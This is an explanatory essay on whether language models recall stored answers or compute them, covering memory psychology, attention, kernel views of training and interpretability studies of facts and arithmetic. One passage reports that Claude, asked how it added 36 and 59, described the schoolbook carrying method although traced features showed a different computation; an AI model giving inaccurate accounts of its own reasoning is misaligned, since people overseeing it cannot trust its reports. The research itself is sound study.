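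In a new study, 142 people and 46 models completed short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table when someone turns on the stove, so it should get colder. People and models both did well on the first and badly on the second. Both also did better at reasoning about someone north of a city than about someone north of a painting, although the geometry is the same.

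People chose the expected answer 71% of the time. The model whose errors most resembled theirs, Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights, scored 61%. Its performance correlated with people's at 0.89 across question categories. The models' answers still helped predict people's even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of each scenario's three-word phrases, so the frequency of the wording doesn't explain the resemblance.

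Some of the "errors" may be sensible readings. Someone who reads about soup and then about a stove will naturally assume that the two are connected, because there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove. Models trained on human writing could have picked up this assumption. The strongest models' answers matched human answers less closely, and their scores were well above the human average, at 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2.

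The study undermines the common inference that a model doesn't reason if it fails after a small change in content. That failure isn't enough evidence by itself, unless we're willing to say the same of people. But the study doesn't rule out frequency effects. A person who can undo a shift of 3 would hardly struggle with a shift of 2, as GPT-4 did.

### New mathematics

The training corpus may contain the answers to puzzles and textbook problems, but it can't contain the answers to open problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language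 that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Nobody had found a proof before, so the model could not have copied this one from its training data. This doesn't rule out approximate retrieval in Kambhampati's sense. A defender of that view can argue that the model recombined methods mathematicians already knew, and that a proof checker rejected the combinations that didn't work.

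The checker can determine whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps reach the theorem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a proof requires 100 choices, with ten valid moves available each time. Every step of all $10^{100}$ routes would pass the checker, but almost none of the routes would reach the theorem. Filtering can explain why a finished proof contains no mistakes, but something else has to pick a promising route.

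Levent Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Because of this human guidance, the most famous of the new results is not the clearest evidence of what a model can do alone.

OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem is better for that purpose, and so is Anthropic's new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short logical conditions. The company reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

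Computer scientists had widely assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and many papers built on that assumption. A system that favored the most common claim in its training data would have repeated the assumption, but the model found an algorithm that proves it false. Common text may still influence these models, but it doesn't always prevent them from refuting a standard assumption of the field.

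If models mostly generated candidates for a checker to filter, we might also expect them to excel at counterexamples, since a search can find one by chance and a program can often confirm it quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, examines the open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of human results over the past decade (a quarter).

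The reply's other claim, that models recombine known methods, is probably largely true. Nadgir and colleagues' theory similarly explains how familiar steps can lead to solutions that no text contains. But retrieval in that broad sense is hard to distinguish from what mathematicians do. These results contradict the narrower view that a model can only produce something close to existing solutions.

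Frequency may still affect which problems models solve. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so the top 100 are also among those with the most literature for a model to train on. They also attract the most attempts. Separating these influences would require comparing success on much-discussed and little-discussed problems of equal difficulty, but it's hard to know how difficult an open problem is until someone solves it.

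## Describing a model's output as memory retrieval

If recombining familiar steps into a new proof counts as retrieval, almost any output would seem to count. Psychologists who study human memory use the word more precisely and describe retrieval with formulas, and computer scientists have shown that similar formulas fit parts of a language model. With these formulas, one can ask what someone is claiming when they call an output "retrieved".

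### Memory as prediction

The psychologist John Anderson developed the rational analysis of memory. A person holds far more memories than they could check one by one, so a good memory system should make each one available in proportion to how likely the person is to need it, which Anderson calls its need probability. The system searches memories in order of need probability, starting with the highest, and stops when the effort of checking another would outweigh the likely benefit.

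Past use helps predict which memories someone will need. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) analysed two years of New York Times headlines, treating each word as a demand on the reader's memory. A word's chance of appearing on a given day closely matched the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. "Reagan" appeared 52 times in one 100-day period, and words that frequent appeared the next day about half the time. Each doubling of the time since a word's last appearance cut its odds of appearing by about 40%. Human memory improves with practice and fades with time along curves of the same general shape. The present situation also helps predict need, and *Recency and Context* adds the similarity between the current context and those in which the person needed the memory before.

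Anderson and Schooler write that their analysis "does not imply a commitment as to the mechanism of retrieval". They claim only that memory behaves as if it made a correct statistical inference. A system could therefore fit the analysis without storing separate memories.

### The activation formula and the fan effect

ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that grew out of Anderson's work, gives each stored item a score called activation. An item is a small unit of knowledge, such as "the hippie is in the park". Dotlačil and de Haan (2021), in *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, derive activation as the logarithm of the odds that the person needs the item now:

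$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}, \qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

The base-level activation, $B_i$, reflects past use, where $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use of item $i$ and $d$ is the decay rate, usually 0.5. If all the uses are equally old, quadrupling their number raises $B_i$ by $\ln 4$, about 1.4, which quadruples the odds. With $d = 0.5$, quadrupling the time since those uses lowers $B_i$ by half as much, which halves the odds.

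The sum adds the contributions of the cues that are present, such as the words "hippie" and "park" in a question. Cues unrelated to item $i$ contribute nothing. $W_j$ is the weight of cue $j$, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from that cue to item $i$. $S$ is the maximum strength, and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of stored items that contain cue $j$.

Suppose someone has learned one fact about a hippie and five about a captain. "Hippie" has a fan of 1, and $\ln 1 = 0$. "Captain" has a fan of 5, so it contributes $\ln 5$, about 1.6, less per unit of cue weight. If a total weight of 1 is split equally between the person and the place, any one fact about the captain has about 0.8 less activation. With ACT-R's default settings, retrieving it takes about 2.2 times as long. Anderson found this slowdown in experiments in 1974, and psychologists call it the fan effect. (The tutorial for the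 software, ACT-R (2005), adds one to the fan for the cue itself, which shrinks the difference from 1.6 to 1.1.)

The logarithm comes from probability. *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (Link, Frassinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the strength of a link measures how much the cue raises the probability that the person needs the item. A cue that occurs in only one fact gives that fact a probability of one, while a cue that occurs in five equally useful facts gives each a probability of one fifth, which lowers the logarithm by $\ln 5$.

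An ideal next-token predictor does the same. If five tokens follow a context equally often, it gives each a probability of 0.2. Link and colleagues also point out that word embeddings trained to predict neighbouring words approximate the same measure of association, even though they store no individual sentences. When the group used embeddings to choose words with related meanings, people were slower and less accurate on facts whose words were close in meaning to more of the other words in the facts they had learned. We would therefore expect training on frequencies to produce a fan effect in a language model, so the effect is weak evidence that the model stores separate memories.

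### Looking things up in the prompt

Transformers do contain an operation that resembles a memory lookup, called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token so far, and returns a weighted average of their values $v_i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

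If three tokens match the query with scores of 3, 1 and 0, they get weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the closest match gets most of the weight but the others still contribute.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, cite a proof by Ramsauer and colleagues that this operation is equivalent to one step of a modern Hopfield network. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, when given a damaged or partial pattern, moves towards the stored one most like it. In the classic version, storing a pattern again strengthens its connections by a fixed amount, which makes the pattern easier to retrieve. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* compares this with how ACT-R adds up a memory's past uses, though in ACT-R the effect of each use also decays over time.

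The keys and values come from the prompt and the text the model has written so far, so attention retrieves information from the current text. The training corpus affects the result only through the model's weights, though some researchers also interpret parts of those weights as a store of keys and values. Attention works the same way whether the model is reciting a poem or adding two numbers, so its presence is not evidence that the model is doing one rather than the other.

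### Looking things up in the corpus

A nearest-neighbour language model really does retrieve examples from its corpus. Before anyone uses it, a program runs a trained network over the corpus and saves an entry for each position: the network's internal representation of the context, and the token that came next. To predict a token, the program finds the saved contexts closest to the current one and lets the tokens that followed them vote, with closer contexts counting for more. It then mixes the vote with the network's own prediction:

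$$P(w \mid c) = \lambda\, P_{\text{neighbours}}(w \mid c) + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{network}}(w \mid c)$$

If the neighbours give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the network gives it 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the result is 0.6. Anyone can list the entries behind the 0.9, delete one and see exactly how that probability changes. Infini-gram works in a similar way but requires the words to match exactly.

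In this strict sense of "retrieval", a system keeps separate records, the cue selects some of them by similarity, and the output depends on the records selected. An ordinary language model has no such list of records, but Pedro Domingos argues that it works as if it did.

### Is a trained network a sum over its training examples?

Domingos (2020) argues in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that training turns a network into something close to a kernel machine. A kernel machine stores its training examples and makes predictions by adding up their contributions, each weighted by the example's similarity to the new input. A function called the kernel measures this similarity.

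The argument follows the weights through training. Each small step adjusts them to lower the loss on the training examples, and this also shifts the network's output for any other input $x$. An example shifts the output more if its own output depends on the weights in a similar way, and if the network's answer to it is still far off. The final output is the initial output plus all these shifts. Morel, a mathematician, gives the formula in lecture slides from 2026:

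$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \int_0^T K_t(x, x_n)\, \ell'_n(t)\, dt$$

$f_0$ is the network before training, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training examples, and $\ell'_n(t)$ measures how the loss on example $n$ would change with the network's output at time $t$. The kernel $K_t(x, x_n)$ compares how the outputs for $x$ and $x_n$ would respond to a small change in each weight.

One objection is that this isn't quite a kernel machine. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same coefficient for every new input. Here the coefficients depend on the input, as Domingos concedes. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), whether such models form a broader class is a matter of discussion.

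The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, while real steps are finite. Later work has largely dealt with this limitation. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for classifiers trained with cross-entropy and finite steps. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the exact form is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step, which is very different from a single memory of the data.

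A bigger problem is that even if the theorem holds exactly, it isn't obvious what it tells us about predictions for new inputs, a question Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) raise in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*. Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and outputs $wx$. If it starts at $w = 0$ and is trained on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), it learns $w = 2$. It then doubles any number, so for 1,000 it gives 2,000.

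The theorem applies here too. The kernel is $x \times x_n$, and the answer for 1,000 is a similarity-weighted sum over the three examples. But by this measure, 1,000 is far more similar to 3 than 2 is. The similarity measure depends on the network, and if the network has learned a rule, the measure reflects that rule. The theorem therefore can't be used to tell whether a network has stored answers or learned to double.

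### Seven memory effects

Another approach is to give language models the memory experiments that psychologists give people. Cao and colleagues, including Schooler from the headline study, tried seven, mostly on GPT-4.1. The model received a list of words, or of facts such as "The captain is in the tower", and then had to say whether each test item had been on the list. Most of the experiments put the list in the prompt, so they tested memory for the prompt rather than for the training data.

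| Change or test | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Recall gets worse; recognition changes little in careful tests | Recognition gets somewhat worse |
| One fact repeated | Recognition of the other facts doesn't suffer | No clear harm to the other facts |
| More facts per person and place | Slower and less accurate | Accuracy falls from 99.1% to 91.5% |
| Nonsense strings in place of words | Less accurate | Accuracy falls from 99.4% to 96.8% |
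| Position in a 12-word list | First and last words easiest to recall | Perfect at every position |
| Related word that wasn't on the list | Often falsely remembered | Called old 11.4% of the time, against 5.3% for other new words |
| Carrying the gist over to new items | Flexible | Partly similar |

Cao and colleagues count five of the effects as shared with people and two, nonsense strings and position, as differences. Their verdict on list length is generous, because they say early in the paper that a decline in recognition with list length would be a difference from people, but later count it as a match because people's recall declines. The position test couldn't have shown an effect, because GPT-4.1 made no errors on it.

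The evidence for false memories in these models is also weak. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", even though it was not on the list. GPT-4.1 wrongly identified about one in nine such words as having been on the list, and the two smaller models, from the Llama and Mistral families, wrongly identified none.

The fan experiment is more informative. In a larger version, the group paired invented names for objects with invented names for places, so that the model couldn't draw on associations from its corpus. Each name appeared in 1 to 20 pairs. The test mixed these pairs with new combinations of the same names.

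| Pairs per name | Old pairs called old (hits) | New combinations called old (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

GPT-4.1 recognized almost every pair it had seen, but at the highest fan it also accepted more than half of the false pairs. In one human study, false alarms likewise rose from 9% to 22% as the fan increased from 1 to 4, while hits did not fall consistently. In another human study, hits fell as well.

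These results count against ACT-R's explanation. In the formula, a higher fan weakens the link from each cue to the correct fact, so the evidence for old pairs should fall. Cao and colleagues measured this evidence as the logarithm of the model's odds of answering "old" rather than "new". For old pairs, it rose from about 6.6 to 8.3. For new combinations, it rose from −4.7 to about 0, where the two answers are equally likely.

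A global-matching theory fits better. Under this theory, an item feels familiar in proportion to its total resemblance to everything on the list. A new combination of two names partly matches two studied pairs if each name occurs in one pair, and 40 if each occurs in 20. The group hasn't yet fitted either theory to the individual answers, and it notes that people and models can show the same effect for different reasons.

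In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) looked for a fan effect that comes from the training data. They gave models a list of birds and asked whether a particular bird, such as a robin, was on it. When the bird was not on the list, Mistral and SOLAR were less certain of its absence if it was a typical bird. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since typical members of a category share more features with other members.

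The evidence is limited, though. Four other models showed no significant effect. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral's weights, so the two positive results are hardly independent. The researchers also left out low-probability answers, using a cutoff they chose after seeing the results. For birds that were on the list, Mistral showed the opposite pattern.

### Earlier and later items in a prompt

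Human memory for a changing fact is subject to two kinds of interference. In retroactive interference, new information makes the old harder to recall, as when a new phone number displaces the previous one. In proactive interference, the old information makes the new harder to recall. In the experiments most like those on language models, people usually show more retroactive than proactive interference.

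*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports the reverse in models. Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque", then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on first values than on latest values.

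When the models got the latest value wrong, 56% of the errors were other values from the same category, and fewer than 1% were values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The models were thus mostly choosing the wrong value from the right category or giving no value. ACT-R's decay term predicts that the latest value is the easiest to retrieve, so the formula also fails to predict these errors.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the bias to attention, which gives early tokens extra influence because every later token can draw on them. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly as well on latest values as on first values, while OpenAI's o1 was among the best on first values and among the worst on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj also report that larger models recall first values better, but the sizes they use for commercial models are guesses. For example, they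 assign GPT-4.1 and its "nano" version the same 1,760 billion weights.

The direction of the bias also depends on the test. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) gave seven models prompts of random tokens in which one token recurred several times. After its last occurrence, all the models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed it earlier. Mistral favoured tokens that had followed the later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba, which doesn't use attention, favoured those that had followed the earlier ones. In the four transformers, switching off the attention heads that find earlier occurrences and copy what came next usually weakened the effect more than switching off random heads.

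Random sequences don't occur in the training corpus, so the models had learned a general way of looking things up that works on text they have never seen. Retrieval from the prompt is itself a learned procedure, so finding that a model retrieves from its prompt is not evidence that it hasn't learned a procedure.

When there is less to remember, language models remember the prompt far better than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.9 digits on average, while every model repeated all 20. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little consistent difference. Their scores moved closer to people's when they had to answer from four short notes instead of the full text, though the pattern of what they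 forgot often still differed. The resemblance to human memory that Cao and colleagues found therefore occurs mainly when the material is easy enough to confuse that models make errors.

### Reaching a person without the name

A model's memory of its training data is harder to test this way, because researchers don't control what the model has learned. Maharjan and Liu (2026) came closest to such a test in *ShadowBench*. They described a person from Wikipedia without giving the name, then asked the model which of several other facts was about the same person. The wrong options were facts about people of the same gender and similar age in the same field. For comparison, they repeated the test with the name included.

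For obscure entertainers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 78% with the name and 62% without it, and GPT-5.4's score dropped by 21 points. Maharjan and Liu conclude that a model's knowledge is tied to names. ACT-R would predict something similar, because a name usually belongs to one well-documented person, while each detail in a description fits many people and so has a high fan.

But the version without the name also requires the model to identify the person, and that extra step could account for the entire drop. A model that identified the right person four times in five, and then did as well as it does with the name, would score about 63% even without lucky guesses. For well-known entertainers, Claude scored 98.5% without the name, so the name can't be an essential cue.

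Models that reasoned in writing often wrote down the missing name first, then answered as if the question had included it. This fits the idea that the models had encoded the fact but needed the name as a cue to recall it. Maharjan and Liu saw the same behavior in Qwen3-8B after training it to forget certain people. The model did worse on direct questions about them, but for popular people it still wrote the name in its reasoning at least 74% of the time.

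### What the description rules out

In its broad form, the retrieval description rules out very little, because any predictor that learns how common things are and what they occur with will roughly fit it. A memory's activation is the sum of its log-odds from past use and the evidence from present cues, which is Bayes' rule in logarithms. McCoy and colleagues used the same rule to predict that models would favour probable answers, without referring to stored memories.

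The description also leaves open what counts as an item. Dotlačil and de Haan model reading a sentence as a series of retrievals, in which the reader recalls how they handled similar grammatical situations and takes the same step again. This may be a good theory of reading, but it counts using grammar as memory retrieval. Addition on paper would also count if someone memorised the 200 possible column cases and retrieved the right one each time, so at that level the same process can be described as either retrieval or calculation.

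More specific versions of the retrieval claim can be tested. ACT-R's formula implied that evidence for old pairs would fall as the fan rose, but the evidence did not fall. The new mathematical results contradict the claim that models retrieve whole answers. It is hard to say what result would count against Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", because it has no fixed unit of storage or measure of similarity.

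Describing a model's output as memory retrieval is most useful for arbitrary facts, where it is clear what would be retrieved. A model that correctly gives a museum's founding year has stored it, found it in the prompt, or guessed.

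## What happens inside the network

A network can produce the same text by recalling an answer or by working it out. To tell which it did, researchers examine the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and outputting a token.

### Reading the activity and changing it

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each layer in turn adds something to it. Probing, as in the work on truth and likelihood, means reading information from the hidden states. Intervention means changing a hidden state or some of the weights and seeing how the output changes.

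A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might detect from the hidden states for "The capital of Australia is" that the country's name has nine letters, even if the model doesn't use that fact to name the capital. Suppose researchers then replace the hidden state for "Australia" with the one for "Poland", and the model answers "Warsaw". This shows that the model uses that state to choose its answer.

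Researchers call this kind of swap patching. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes interventions as the gold standard for finding where a network does something, though they take a lot of computation. But a large enough intervention will damage almost any network, so a wrong answer afterwards doesn't prove that the altered part held the fact.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

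Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward part has almost the same formula as a memory:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

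Here $x$ is the hidden state and $f$ is a simple function. The layer compares $x$ with each key $k_i$, and the better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ it adds to the output. Each key and its value make up one neuron. These keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt, unlike the keys and values in attention.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the input, and that its value raises the probability of the tokens that usually follow that pattern. For example, a key might match contexts such as "educated at", and its value would make the names of universities more likely. If they are right, the network contains something like Nguyen's n-gram rules.

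As with attention, the formula alone is weak evidence that feed-forward layers retrieve stored knowledge, because it is the same whatever a layer has learned. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of these layers. Stronger evidence would show which inputs activate the keys and how the values affect the answer.

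### How a fact comes out

In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how a language model recalls facts by altering its hidden states. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is". They then scrambled the representation of "Australia" so that the model lost the answer, and repeated the scrambled run many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the first run. If the right answer came back, the restored state carried information needed for it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* summarises the results as showing that recall depends on an early retrieval step in the feed-forward layers, at the tokens that name the subject, and on a separate, later step.

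Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the early layers add many of the subject's attributes to its hidden state. Attention then extracts the attribute requested in the prompt.

Attention selects the right attribute from the enriched state rather than just passing along the top-ranked token. The group converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of possible tokens and found that when attention put the right attribute first, that attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state. Replacing the enriched states with ones from earlier layers cut the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%, so enrichment matters, but at least half of the extractions still succeeded without it.

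This looks a lot like a lookup in which the name selects a record and the question selects an entry in that record. It may also help explain the reversal curse, since a link stored with the band Oasis would be hard to retrieve from the name of a club.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) later tested whether researchers could control a fact wherever they had located it, by trying to predict which interventions would change the intended behaviour without damaging anything else. The most useful predictor was the result of a small trial intervention. Knowing where information is stored is thus a poor substitute for testing what a change there does, and a fact may well have no single location in the network.

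### Frequent relations take a simpler form

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that frequency affects how networks represent relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. This goes beyond strengthening each stored record, which might be frequency's only effect if recall works by lookup.

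Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ the final hidden state, from which the model produces "trumpet". Many layers of complicated arithmetic lie between the two. Yet for some relations, one simple formula approximates the whole computation:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

The same table of numbers $W$ and list $b$ also take "Cat Stevens" to "guitar" and work for nearly every other musician, so the relation has a linear representation. The group estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ and averaging the results.

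They then tested each formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often the formula can guide an edit to the model's hidden state that changes its answer to a chosen one, such as editing the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model says "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training often gives the same answer to everything, and a formula can match that answer without capturing the relation.

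Researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens of training data for some 10,000 names and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight stages of the OLMo models' training. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, relations almost always had a good linear representation, which the group defined as a causality score above 0.9:

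| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

The point in training at which a relation passed the threshold didn't affect whether it had a good linear representation. Some relations had passed it after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, and already had good linear representations. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

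Models can also recall facts whose frequency is well below the threshold. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but editing the hidden state worked only 44% of the time. How the model recalls such facts is an open question.

The fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet must already be in $s$, because $W$ and $b$ are the same for every musician. When a relation is frequent, the model seems to gain a shared way of reading out such facts, which is closer to a general procedure than to a stronger memory of each musician. Retrieval and procedure are hard to separate here, since the procedure only works if the fact is stored.

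Merullo and colleagues say they can't show causation, because that would require retraining models on data with different frequencies. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a country's largest city changes less often than a company's chief executive. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how many times any one fact must appear in the training data.

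### Estimating the corpus from the network

The group also trained a statistical model to estimate, from the network's linear representations, how often a name such as "The Beatles" occurs in a corpus. On relations left out of the statistical model's training, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when the estimates used only the language model's probabilities and accuracy.

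The method partly carried over to a network with a different corpus. When fitted on OLMo, it estimated counts in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% using probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, it was that accurate only 49% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing the average. Estimates of co-occurrence were barely more accurate than guessing in either setting.

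Individual estimates can be far off. The method estimated Princess Diana's count in the corpus at 5,826 from Prince William's link to her, and at 131 from Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. Still, the network's representations roughly encode how often things occur in the corpus, including some information that isn't in its output probabilities.

### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

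McCoy and colleagues' account predicts that a model will favour probable answers when it is uncertain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a related effect for the simplest kind of frequency, how often each token occurs in the whole corpus. The less certain Pythia 410M was about the next token, the closer its probabilities were to these overall frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when nothing in the context helps.

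The group then found neurons in the last layer that adjust this tendency. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for token $i$, and $p_i$ for the token's overall frequency. A shift of size $\alpha$ along what the group calls the token frequency direction has this effect:

$$z_i \to z_i + \alpha \log p_i, \qquad P(i) \propto e^{z_i}\, p_i^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token 100 times as common as another gains a tenfold advantage over it. If $\alpha$ is 1, the network multiplies each token's original probability by the token's frequency, much as Bayes' rule does. A negative $\alpha$ favours rare tokens.

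To identify the neurons, the researchers held each one at its average activity and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while keeping the scores fixed along the frequency direction. For a few neurons, much of the effect disappeared, which shows that they had been acting through token frequency. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have such neurons too.

On average, Pythia 410M predicts common tokens more often than they occur. One of its neurons corrects some of this excess by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies. A network can therefore contain both a bias towards common text and components that counteract it.

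This is direct evidence of the kind of pull we would expect from McCoy and colleagues' account, but it comes only from small models and a few neurons. It also concerns only single tokens, so it can't explain why a model repeats a popular misconception made up of ordinary words.

### One addition, step by step

The best-known evidence for calculation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt,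 then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

When the prompt asks for 36 + 59, the features form an approximate path and an exact one:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | One number is somewhere near 57 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Exact last digit | One number ends in 9 | Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

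The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The second step of the exact path uses the single-digit addition table, which the model has memorised, as many people have. The rest of the computation is unlike the method taught in schools. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described that method, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2. The traced features are evidently only part of the mechanism.

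The same table entry, a feature for adding 6 and 9, is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active as the model predicted the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement lasting about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6.

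The same component does the same job in the sum "36 + 59 = 95" and in a journal reference. We wouldn't expect this if answers depended on associations tied to particular phrases, because a stored copy of the sum would not help with the reference. Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse across languages. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, the model gave the opposite of "hot".

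### Do narrow rules count as retrieval?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each favour certain answers. For example, one neuron promotes "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it as responding when the result is between 4 and 6. No single rule carries out addition, and the model produces the right answer because several rules favour it at once. The features in Claude are broadly similar, and almost none of them represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

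Each of these rules could fairly be called a memory, like the single-digit sums people use to add on paper. But the table of last digits has only 100 entries, and a network that combines it with a rough estimate can get a sum right even if that sum never appears in the corpus. The network retrieves the last digit of 6 + 9 but has to construct the 95. "Calculation" seems the better word when a network combines a small number of stored parts to solve many problems whose answers it hasn't stored. The word fits less well if the network needs a separate rule for every few cases.

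Narrow rules would also explain how a model that calculates can still be sensitive to frequency. Training builds each rule from examples, and more of those examples involve common numbers. If the rules for some range of numbers are weak or missing, the model will make mistakes in that range, even though it never stored the sums. This is one possible reason for the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J. Rules learned for two-digit numbers also may not work for ten-digit ones, whereas the school method works for both.

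### Two steps to a capital

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Claude could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The model used two paths from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The other was more direct. To test the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still contained "Dallas", the intermediate step must have influenced the answer.

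The model recalled a common fact at each step here, but it combined these facts without writing anything down. Prystawski and colleagues describe a similar process in written reasoning, where familiar links make up for a missing direct association. This also means that a shortcut and a longer inference can contribute to the same answer, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

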